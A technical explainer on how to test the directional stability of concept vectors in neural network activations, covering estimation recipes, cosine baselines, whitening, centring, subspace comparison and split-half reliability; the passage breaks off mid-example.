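# Directional stability of concept vectors: testing it by removing data and dimensions, and what it shows

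## What a concept vector is and what a stability test asks

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a neural network's activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as sentiment, honesty or stripes. Directional stability is how little that direction turns when researchers estimate it again after one specified change, such as using fewer examples. Researchers use concept vectors to measure how strongly a concept is present in a text and to steer a model's output towards or away from that concept. A direction that depends on chance features of one small sample is poorly suited to both uses.

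### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of d numbers, called activations, for each token. In a large language model, d is usually in the thousands. Each list is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer.

Suppose a shop collects messages from its customers. A pleased customer writes, "The kettle came today and it works perfectly." An annoyed one writes, "This is my third kettle, and it leaks like the other two." At a given layer of a language model, each message gives one point in activation space, once the researcher has chosen which tokens to read. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, read the last token, while Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, average over all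 the tokens after the first fifty. If the layer encodes the writer's mood, the points from pleased messages should lie mostly to one side of the points from annoyed ones. The two sets of messages are the poles, and the direction from one to the other is the candidate concept vector.

The idea behind this is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features of their input as directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes it as a sum:

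h(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + …

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, each φ is a fixed direction for one feature, and each f(x) is a number measuring how strongly that feature is present in x. In this picture, if a message is somewhat annoyed, somewhat polite and about a kettle, its activation is the sum of the directions for those three features, each multiplied by its strength.

It is still an open question how far this picture holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which directions represent every feature a network uses, from a weak form, in which they represent some. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute, and the survey concludes that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning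 only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Its best illustration is a small model that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy on the model's activations. The same kind of classifier reached 99 per cent at one layer when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone".

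### Three recipes

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Average the activations of the pleased messages, average those of the annoyed messages, and subtract:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

The first sum runs over the n₊ pleased messages and the second over the n₋ annoyed ones. Suppose each message is represented by three numbers. If the pleased average is (2, 1, 0) and the annoyed average is (0, 1, 1), the difference-in-means vector is (2, 0, −1). The second number cancels because it is the same in both averages. The vector keeps every difference between the averages, including unintended ones, so if annoyed customers also write longer messages, part of the vector may reflect length. A property that differs between the poles along with the concept, as length does here, is called a confound.

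A concept vector depends on the opposite pole as much as on the concept. Contrasting pleased with annoyed gives a different direction from contrasting pleased with indifferent, so Scherbakov and colleagues define each vector by a pair of concepts. They had language models write stories for 1,036 such pairs. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a variant on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the activations over stories about each of 171 emotion words, then subtracted the mean across the emotions from each average. Their "angry" vector therefore points towards anger from the average emotion rather than from a single opposite.

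A second recipe trains a classifier. A linear probe assigns each message a probability of being pleased,

P(pleased) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h(x) + b))),

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels. The weight vector w is the probe vector. It stands at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it to work on images as the concept activation vector, or CAV. To get a CAV for "striped" they trained a classifier to tell pictures of striped things from random pictures, and then asked whether a small step along the vector would raise an image network's score for "zebra".

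The difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a probe vector also depends on how the points scatter around those centres and on the training settings. With few examples and thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can often separate the labelled points without error. Gao and colleagues point out that plain logistic regression then has no finite solution, because making the weight vector w longer keeps improving the fit. They add a penalty on the length of w and choose its strength using held-out data.

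The two recipes sometimes find nearly the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to fit directions to positive and negative adjectives in the first layer of GPT-2 small. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The difference-in-means vector and the probe vector had a similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair among the five methods scored 0.73, compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction. These results come from one early layer of a small model and a list of adjectives, which is a far easier case than angry customers.

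The third recipe uses no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few directions at a time. Each direction is called a dictionary feature. Someone then names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. In the kettle shop, the researcher would search the dictionary for a feature that is active on complaints and inactive on thanks. The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding with few directions, and nothing in it rewards finding a direction for "annoyed". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success at this objective yields one workable set of directions but does not show that it is the only one.

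### The stability test

A stability test holds one of these recipes fixed, changes one thing, estimates the vector again and measures how far it has turned. Besides the formula, the recipe includes the layer, the tokens, any rescaling of the activations, the classifier, the rule for choosing its settings and the way the text is presented to the model. When Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories once as bare text and once as a user's message, the vectors from the two presentations had an average cosine similarity of 0.949. The difference is small, but a researcher who changed both the presentation and the examples could not tell which had caused it.

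If the method for estimating the vector includes a tuning step, each re-estimation has to repeat that step. Gao and colleagues, for example, choose the penalty strength again each time they remove examples.

Four sorts of change come up in the literature.

1. Which examples happened to be in the sample. The shop draws another 200 messages from the same inbox, or drops a fifth of the ones it has. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study a special case, the random pictures that serve as the second pole of a CAV: each new draw gives a somewhat different vector. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, trained the same probe on 1,000 resampled datasets for each concept and treated the resulting cloud of vectors as the object of study.
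2. Which kinds of examples the data include. The shop leaves out every message about late delivery, or every message in German. This asks for more than a fresh sample does, because the remaining messages may differ from the missing ones in a systematic way.
3. Which dimensions of activation space remain. The researcher deletes some of the d coordinates, or projects out whole directions, and estimates the vector in what is left.
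4. Which training run, layer or model supplies the activations. *DUNE* (2026) compares dictionaries that come from identical data and differ only in their random starting point. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models and finds that their directions rotate substantially on the way.

The phrase "directional stability" is also used more narrowly, to mean only how much a vector's direction changes between adjacent layers. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what was changed. For example, a vector's direction may barely change when a fifth of the messages are removed, but change a lot when all the German ones are.

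Kim and colleagues noted that a randomly chosen set of images will also produce a CAV. They therefore retrained each vector against many batches of random pictures, typically 500 batches, and discarded concepts whose results were not consistent. They checked the consistency of a statistic computed from the vectors, the share of zebra pictures for which a step towards "striped" raised the zebra score. They did not measure the angle between the vectors.

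### Two senses of ablation

Ablation means removal, and papers on concept vectors use the word for two procedures that answer different questions.

In the first, the researcher removes part of what the vector was estimated from and estimates it again. Data ablation removes examples or content within them, while dimension ablation removes coordinates or directions of activation space. The model itself runs as before, and the result is the angle between the old vector and the new one. Gao and colleagues mean data ablation when they ask for concept vectors that are "directionally stable under ablation". They drop a random 20 per cent of the examples and re-estimate the vector, do this twenty times, and compare the resulting directions pair by pair.

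The second procedure, directional ablation, leaves the vector as it is and removes it from the activations. With u for the concept vector scaled to length 1, every activation h becomes

h − (h·u)u,

which has no component left along u. A researcher may do this to stored activations and ask whether a new classifier can still tell pleased from annoyed. Or the researcher may do it inside the running model and watch the output. Tigges and colleagues took the second course with their sentiment direction in a task where a language model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy disappeared. That number describes the model's dependence on a direction. It contains no information about whether another sample of reviews would have led to the same direction.

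The two procedures are easy to confuse because both can use the same projection. Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their readings, so they computed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral transcripts and projected those out of their emotion vectors. For a difference of averages, this gives the same vector as removing the directions from the activations before estimating. It is therefore a dimension ablation, although they did it to clean the vectors, not to test them. Readers can tell which procedure a paper used by whether the researchers then measured how far a new estimate turned or a change in what a classifier or the model could do.

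### Four claims about a vector

A paper that presents an "annoyance vector" may be making any of four claims.

1. The vector separates labelled examples: new messages from pleased writers score higher along it than new messages from annoyed ones.
2. The vector would be found again: the same recipe, after a stated change, gives nearly the same direction.
3. The vector tracks the named concept: its score follows the writer's mood, and not length, swearing or the word "refund".
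4. The model uses the direction: what the model writes depends on the activation along it.

Accuracy on held-out messages is evidence that a concept vector separates the two groups, but not that its direction is stable, because many different directions can separate the same groups. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors estimated from eight stories per pole already classified well, while two independent estimates still pointed in quite different directions. A stable direction can also separate the groups poorly, because with enough messages even a slight average difference yields a reproducible direction, though the individual messages overlap almost completely.

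Testing the third claim requires examples in which mood and its correlates vary independently. Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* why accuracy is not enough to test it. Suppose one score is 1 for every pleased message and 0 for every annoyed one, and a second score is the same but adds 0.5 whenever the message is short. On the second score, pleased messages get 1 or 1.5 and annoyed ones get 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore separate the groups perfectly, but only the second changes when a pleased customer adds three more sentences of praise to a short message. Repeating the analysis on fresh samples cannot expose the problem if every sample contains the same correlation. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of chemical properties in the internal space of a generative model, refitted each direction on 100 bootstrap resamples of the training data and found a median cosine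 close to 1 for nearly all properties, but warns that such stability is not evidence that the directions are free of confounds.

Even success on new topics may not settle the third claim. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the emotion-story protocol of Sofroniew and colleagues on newly written stories, using averaged static word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. These separated each of twelve emotions from the other eleven with an area under the curve of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of what looks like a concept in such a test may therefore be vocabulary.

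The fourth claim concerns cause and effect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing research from 2016 to 2019 catalogued a wealth of information in activations, and caution that its presence needs careful interpretation. Later layers may ignore information that a layer carries. Joshi and colleagues add that an earlier layer may encode a different concept that shapes both the activations under study and the output, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Evidence of causation has to come from changing the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and computed a chess-style rating for each activity from the choices. Adding the "blissful" vector on the words for an activity raised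 its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By Joshi and colleagues' criteria, such a result supports the claim that intervening at that place changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the vector is the mechanism behind the behaviour, or that the effect will carry over to other inputs.

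## Measuring the angle between two directions

A stability test compares the original vector with a re-estimate, and researchers usually measure the angle between them using cosine similarity. Whether a cosine counts as high depends on the number of dimensions, how unevenly the activations spread through them, and whether the vector is meant for reading texts or for steering.

### Cosine, angle and sine distance

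For vectors u and v with an angle θ between them,

cos θ = u·v / (|u| |v|).

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the directions. In the kettle shop example, the original vector was (2, 0, −1). If a second sample of messages gives (2, 1, −1), then u·v is 5, the lengths are √5 and √6, the cosine is 0.91, and the angle is 24 degrees.

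The sine distance between two vectors u and v is sin θ = √(1 − cos²θ). When both vectors have length 1, the sine distance is the length of the part of v at right angles to u, and cos²θ is the share of v's squared length that lies along u.

| Cosine | Angle | Sine distance | Share of squared length in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 81% |
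| 0.7 | 46° | 0.71 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.99 | 1% |

When two directions are nearly parallel, their cosine changes slowly as the angle between them grows. A fall from 1 to 0.99 is a turn of 8 degrees, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is a turn of less than one degree. Cosines of 0.999 and 0.99 look similar, but the second angle is about three times as large. For very stable vectors, the angle or the sine distance is therefore clearer than the cosine.

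The sign of the cosine matters whenever the two ends of a direction have different labels. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define directions so that the step from "king" to "queen" is opposite to the step from "queen" to "king", although both lie on one line. A re-estimated annoyance vector with a cosine of −0.95 to the original would label pleased customers as annoyed, but its sine distance would be 0.31, the same as for a cosine of +0.95.

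Sometimes the sign of the cosine carries no information. Software that finds the direction of greatest variance returns u or −u arbitrarily, and directional ablation gives the same result for both. In such cases researchers take the absolute value, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) do in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. The baseline for comparison is then the mean absolute cosine between random directions, which is about 0.8/√d in d dimensions rather than zero.

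### Chance levels

Two random unit vectors in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the first axis is chosen to lie along one vector, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and it is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square has mean 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.016 at d = 4,096.

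A cosine above chance is weak evidence that two directions closely match. Scherbakov and colleagues found cosines of only 0.39 to 0.47 between two vectors estimated independently from eight stories per pole. These values are more than twenty standard deviations above chance, but they correspond to angles of 62 to 67 degrees, and less than a quarter of each vector's squared length lies along the other.

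Random unit vectors are also the wrong comparison for vectors computed from activations. Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and any average of them leans towards the directions of greatest variance. Suppose ten directions carry half the variance in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the other half is spread evenly over the rest. Splitting a batch of messages into two groups at random and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a vector that represents no concept. The cosine between two such vectors, each from a different batch, has a standard deviation of about 0.15, some ten times the value for random unit vectors.

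Shuffling the labels measures this level directly. The researcher keeps the activations, assigns the labels "pleased" and "annoyed" at random, and reruns the whole procedure, reshuffling many times. The shuffled samples have to overlap as much as the real ones did, because two estimates that share most of their examples will agree even when the labels mean nothing.

Shuffled labels miss some sources of agreement, because real poles differ in systematic ways that random groups do not. Comparisons with vectors for other concepts, made by the same method from the same kind of text, help account for these differences. If the annoyance vector has a cosine of 0.5 with its re-estimate and 0.45 with a formality vector, most of the agreement is unrelated to annoyance. For the upper end of the scale, split-half agreement (the cosine between vectors from two disjoint halves of the data) shows how much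 agreement the amount of data allows.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether concept vectors in 17 language models lie mainly in directions along which the models' output word vectors vary little. (A model has one output word vector for each token it can produce, and scores the token by taking the dot product of that vector and the model's final activation.) The paper first used as a baseline a vector whose squared length along each direction is proportional to the variance along that direction. Against this baseline, the concept vectors favored low-variance directions in all 17 models. But random vectors, which on average spread evenly over all directions, also fell below the baseline. Compared with random vectors in the same model, the concept vectors favored low-variance directions in 13 models.

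The chance level in two-way classification can also be higher than 50 per cent. In 2023 *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, tested directions in Llama-2-7b-chat on pairs of sentences, one describing a more pleasant event than the other. Random directions picked the more pleasant sentence about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen the sign of every direction, including the random ones, so that it pointed towards higher utility. This raises a random direction's accuracy above 50 per cent even if the direction captures nothing in particular.

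### The spread of the activations

A researcher who monitors texts with a concept vector u uses only the reading h·u, which is one number per activation h. Two vectors may give nearly the same readings even when the angle between them is wide, or unrelated readings when it is moderate.

Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The correlation between the readings along u and along v is

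r = uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu · vᵀSv).

If S is the same in all directions, r equals the cosine. Otherwise the two can differ greatly, even in two dimensions. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71.

- If the first coordinate has variance 100 and the second has variance 1, then uᵀSv = 70.7, uᵀSu = 100 and vᵀSv = 50.5. The reading correlation is 0.995.
- If the variances are the other way round, then uᵀSv = 0.707, uᵀSu = 1 and vᵀSv = 50.5. The reading correlation is 0.10.

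In the first case, both readings follow the first coordinate, so the two vectors would rank messages in almost the same order. In the second case, v's reading mostly follows the second coordinate, which has no weight in u.

Computing r doesn't require estimating S, which has over eight million distinct entries at d = 4,096. It is enough to compute both readings on every text and correlate the two lists. The texts need to be chosen carefully, because r describes the vectors on those texts only. Pooling the two poles also inflates r. If the gap between the poles is four times the spread within each pole for both vectors, and the readings are unrelated within each pole, the pooled correlation is still 0.8 because both vectors separate the poles. Correlating within each pole avoids this. The reference level comes from the readings of shuffled-label vectors on the same texts, since a few high-variance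 directions will make even arbitrary vectors' readings correlate.

Unlike monitoring, steering depends on where the added vector moves the activations. The cosine compares two such moves directly, so a vector may be stable enough for monitoring but too unstable for steering.

### Probes, displacements and whitening

Different methods can also give different directions for the same concept because reading a concept and steering with it can require different vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it out. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to an activation for "cat" and (1, 1)/√2 for "happy". A probe that responds to "cat" but not to "happy" must be at right angles to the "happy" direction, so it points along (1, −1). This probe reads "cat" perfectly, yet it lies 45 degrees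 from the direction that represents "cat".

In the utility experiment, logistic regression had the best accuracy of all the methods, about 83 per cent, but at layer 15 its weight vector had low cosine similarity with every other method's direction, while most of the other directions were similar to one another. The cosine similarity of 0.99 that Tigges and colleagues found between a probe vector and a difference-in-means vector therefore does not hold everywhere. A low cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors does not show that either is unstable, because a stability test keeps the method fixed.

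*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the difference formally. A difference-in-means vector v is a displacement, so if a matrix A transforms all the activations, v becomes Av. A probe vector w must instead become (A⁻¹)ᵀw for its readings to stay the same. Both are stored as lists of d numbers, so software can compute a cosine between them, but the cosine is meaningful only once the researcher has chosen how to measure angles in the space.

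Whitening is one such way. It replaces each activation h, after subtracting the mean, with S^(−1/2)h, so that the activations vary equally in every direction and no coordinate correlates with another. By the rules above, a displacement v becomes S^(−1/2)v and a probe vector w becomes S^(1/2)w. The cosine between two whitened probe vectors is then exactly the reading correlation r. The cosine between two whitened displacements is a different quantity,

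uᵀS⁻¹v / √(uᵀS⁻¹u · vᵀS⁻¹v),

and in the two-dimensional example it gives the opposite answers: 0.10 where the reading correlation was 0.995, and 0.995 where it was 0.10. A step of one unit is tiny along a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and large along one with a standard deviation of 1, so whitening lets the second coordinate dominate the comparison. A paper that reports a whitened cosine has to state which rule it applied.

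Whitening displacements also creates practical problems. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, S has no inverse, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal, and the result then depends on that constant. Whitening also magnifies the vector's sampling noise in directions where the variance is small, because it divides by that variance.

Park and colleagues reach a similar formula from a different starting point. A language model's probability for the next token depends only on the product of its final activation with each output word vector γ. Multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the final activations by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, and every probability stays the same, while the angles between word vectors change. Training therefore does not single out any one way of measuring angles. To choose one, they require that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as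 male/female and English/French, should be at right angles. Under some assumptions this leads to the causal inner product,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output word vectors over the vocabulary. They tried it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs came out nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions mostly made sense, with verb forms in one cluster and pairs of languages in another.

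This product has considerable drawbacks for anyone testing stability. Its derivation assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the word's value on one concept gives no information about its value on any other concept that can vary separately from the first. The derivation also leaves d free parameters, which Park and colleagues set to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. They define the product on output word vectors and do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers often estimate concept vectors.

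Later tests give little reason to accept the drawbacks of the causal inner product by default. Acharya and colleagues used it to map concepts from one language's representation to another's, in 17 models and four language pairs. It beat plain alignment in 50.3 per cent of comparisons. A fake version that stretched by the same amounts but along random axes beat it in 51.0 per cent. This tests only one application, but it gives no sign that the particular axes matter. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the right angles found by Park and colleagues appear "practically everywhere", including where they should not. High dimension and whitening can both produce them, so a near-zero whitened cosine between two concept vectors is poor evidence that the model represents the concepts separately.

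A sensible practice is to report the ordinary cosine and add the whitened one as a check. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) does the reverse for the output word vectors of the model Gemma 2B. Its main analysis uses whitened vectors, and an appendix repeats the analysis without whitening, with similar conclusions.

In some parts of a network, even the ordinary cosine can mislead. An attention head calculates how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a "query" vector with a "key" vector. Yao and colleagues point out that transforming the queries and applying the compensating transformation to the keys changes the cosine between two keys without changing anything the model computes. That cosine therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, the running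 total to which each layer adds its output. Scherbakov and colleagues take their vectors from the residual stream.

### A shared mean

Cosines measure angles from the origin, but activations usually cluster around a point some distance from it. This shared offset makes vectors look similar even when they otherwise differ. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured the effect using k-means clustering, which groups activations and represents each group by its average, or centroid. They computed the mean cosine between centroids before and after subtracting the overall mean from the activations.

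| Model | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m (language, layer 6) | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| DinoV2 (images) | 0.298 | −0.001 |

A moderate offset is enough to produce a cosine of 0.362. If each centroid is the shared mean plus its own deviation, and the deviations are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between two centroids is the squared length of the mean divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the mean and one deviation. A cosine of 0.362 then requires a mean only about three quarters as long as a deviation.

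The subtraction that produces a difference-in-means vector already removes the mean, along with anything else that is identical in both poles. Scherbakov and colleagues sometimes put a description naming both concepts before each story, and it dropped out because it was the same for both poles. A probe with an offset term is also unaffected, since the offset absorbs the shift.

The mean remains in the average of a single pole, in centroids, and in dictionary features that stay close to the data, so all of these need centring before comparison. Features from separately trained dictionaries also need matching first, because they come in no fixed order. The mean also affects the cosine between an activation and a concept vector, which Scherbakov and colleagues use as their reading. It shifts the readings by a different amount for each concept, so zero is not a neutral score. To compare several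 concepts, they convert each concept's readings to standard deviations from that concept's average over a reference set.

Centring requires a single mean computed over everything being compared, because subtracting each pole's own mean would remove the concept. Subtracting the average of a set of concept vectors also lowers the cosines between K otherwise unrelated vectors to about −1/(K − 1). With the 171 emotions of Sofroniew and colleagues, this is −0.006, which is harmless, but with five emotions it is −0.25, which a researcher might mistake for a real opposition.

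Some researchers also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung advise against this for language models, because a model's activation coordinates are arbitrary and centring alone makes the cosine usable. Rescaling reduces the weight of the few coordinates with very large values, but it also changes the angles the test is meant to measure.

### Concepts that need several directions

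Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which no single direction can capture. For such concepts, the test should be applied to a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of k directions. Comparing the directions one by one can mislead, because infinitely many pairs of axes span the same plane. If both axes are rotated by 45 degrees within the plane, each has a cosine of 0.71 with its original direction, even though the plane is unchanged.

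Two k-dimensional subspaces can be compared using their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only among vectors at right angles to those already chosen from the same subspace, until there are k angles. If the columns of matrix A are k perpendicular unit vectors from the first subspace, and the columns of B are k perpendicular unit vectors from the second, then the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB, which any numerical library will compute.

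The average of the squared cosines gives a single figure for the overlap:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k.

The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a d-dimensional space, its chance level is k/d, because a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. At d = 4,096, the chance level is 0.0005 for a plane (k = 2) and 0.024 for a 100-dimensional subspace.

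Pairs of subspaces can have the same overlap even when they are arranged differently. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes with both principal angles at 45 degrees. The individual angles distinguish these cases, but the smallest one comes from the best-matching pair of directions, so its cosine can be well above zero by chance. For two random subspaces of 100 dimensions at d = 4,096, that cosine is about 0.3. As with single vectors, subspaces that the same method finds after shuffling the labels are a more realistic reference than random ones.

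The researcher should fix k, the number of directions kept, before the test. If the second and third directions carry nearly equal variance, a fresh sample can swap their order, and the plane spanned by the first two will seem to change abruptly.

### Averaging over layers

Researchers often compute each vector at every layer and want one number for how similar two concepts or two estimates are. They can compute a cosine at each layer and average the cosines, or average each vector over the layers and compute one cosine. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two procedures on vectors for risk-taking, built in nine ways for four language models. The results differed by roughly a factor of eight.

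Averaging a concept's vectors across layers before taking the cosine can give a different result from averaging the cosines at each layer, because a concept's direction changes with depth. In the models tested, the absolute cosine between a vector and its own version two layers away was about 0.5, and eight layers away it was near the random level for all but one of the nine methods. Averaging the vectors first therefore mixes directions that have little in common. With ten layers, the numerator of the cosine between two averaged vectors contains 100 products, only ten of which compare vectors at the same layer. Vectors from later layers also tend to dominate the average unless they are rescaled, because activations grow longer as they pass through the network. Taking absolute values adds another difference. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.6 at one layer and −0.6 at another, the average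 absolute cosine is 0.6, but the averaged vectors may be perpendicular.

Cosines between vectors from the same layer avoid these problems, and averaging them across layers is reasonable when the layers roughly agree. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the kinds of method used to produce a pair of vectors explained 60 per cent of the variation in their cosines, and depth explained another 4.5 per cent. When depth explains more than that, it is better to plot the cosines by layer.

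| Question | Metric | Reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the re-estimated vector steer in the same direction? | Signed cosine or angle at one layer | Shuffled-label vectors and other concepts' vectors as a floor; split-half agreement as a ceiling |
| Do two vectors mark the same line, whichever way they point? | Absolute cosine or sine distance | 0.8/√d for the mean absolute cosine of random vectors; shuffled-label vectors |
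| Do two vectors score texts alike? | Reading correlation within each pole, on stated texts | Reading correlation of shuffled-label vectors on the same texts |
| Are two displacements alike relative to the natural spread of activations? | Whitened cosine, beside the ordinary one | Other concepts' vectors after the same whitening |
| Do two centroids or dictionary features agree? | Cosine after subtracting one overall mean | Cosines between unrelated centroids or features, also centred |
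| Do two sets of k directions span the same subspace? | Principal angles and their mean squared cosine | k/d for the mean squared cosine; subspaces from shuffled labels |
| Do two vectors agree across many layers? | Cosine at each layer, then the average | The same average for shuffled-label vectors |

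## Estimating the vector again from fewer or different examples

A vector estimated from 200 messages depends partly on which 200 messages were used. Researchers can usually measure how much by dividing or resampling the dataset they have, without needing a second one.

### Split halves

Split-half agreement compares the vectors from two random halves of the examples. A single split can give a high cosine by chance, so researchers usually repeat the procedure with new random splits and average the cosines. A hundred splits of the same 200 messages still come from one sample, so a standard error calculated as if they were a hundred independent experiments will be far too small.

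Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, on messages much like the kettle shop's. They had 100 pairs of messages in each of three languages, one message pleased and the other annoyed, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. They kept all the pairs on a topic in the same half, because messages on one topic have more in common than their mood. If complaints about late delivery are in both halves, features specific to late delivery shift both vectors in the same direction. This raises the cosine between the vectors, although a sample with other topics would not reproduce the agreement.

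The same precaution applies to any group of related examples. Scherbakov and colleagues kept each story together with its opposite-pole counterpart, which a language model had written from the same setup. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran 180 versions of a prompt for each of 768 patients. When they tested difference-in-means vectors, they kept all of a patient's activations on the same side of every split.

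Choosing the layer also requires separate data. Computing split-half agreement at every layer and reporting the highest value overstates the agreement, because the highest value is partly due to chance. Suppose a model has 35 layers, the true agreement is 0.1 at every layer, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the measurements were independent, the highest of the 35 would average about 0.3. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward. Said and colleagues chose each layer on ten topics and measured agreement on the other fifteen.

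### How agreement grows with the number of examples

For difference-in-means vectors, we can calculate the agreement to expect from a sample of a given size. Let δ be the vector the recipe would give with unlimited data from the same source. With n examples per pole, the estimate is v = δ + e, where e is the sampling error. Since e is the difference between the errors of two averages, its expected squared length is T/n, where T is the variance of one pleased example plus the variance of one annoyed example, each summed over all d coordinates.

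Take two vectors from separate samples. Their product is

v₁·v₂ = |δ|² + δ·e₁ + δ·e₂ + e₁·e₂.

The last three terms average zero, because the errors are independent and have mean zero. If the errors spread over many dimensions, these terms are also small in any single case. The squared length of each vector is about |δ|² + T/n, so the expected cosine is approximately

r(n) = |δ|² / (|δ|² + T/n) = n / (n + k), where k = T/|δ|².

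The number k is the noise ratio. With n = k examples per pole, two independent estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Doubling the sample gives r(2n) = 2n/(2n + k). In terms of the agreement r at the original size, this is

r(2n) = 2r / (1 + r),

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. Psychologists have used it since 1910 to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves. It serves the same purpose here. The vector that a researcher goes on to use comes from all the examples, while split-half agreement describes vectors from half of them. If the halves agree at 0.80, two independent samples of the full size should agree at 1.6/1.8, or 0.89.

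Each noisy estimate is also closer to δ than two such estimates are to each other. The cosine between a single estimate and δ is about |δ|/√(|δ|² + T/n), which is √r. If two estimates have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with δ, the direction they would reach with unlimited data.

| Agreement of two independent estimates | Cosine of each to the limiting direction | Examples per pole | If k = 3 | If k = 10 |
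|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | k | 3 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 4k | 12 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 9k | 27 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 19k | 57 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 99k | 297 | 990 |

As the number of examples grows, a concept vector converges on a direction that depends on the method used to compute it and the source of the texts. With more messages from the same inbox, the vector converges on the average difference between pleased and annoyed messages in that inbox, including any difference in length.

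The calculation also shows how much a shared topic can inflate agreement. Suppose |δ|² is 1, each topic shifts the difference between the poles by a random vector with total variance 4, and each pair of messages adds another 4 to the variance. The shop has 16 topics, with two pairs on each.

- If whole topics go to one half, each half has 8 topics and 16 pairs. The squared error is 4/8 + 4/16 = 0.75, and the expected cosine is 1/1.75 = 0.57.
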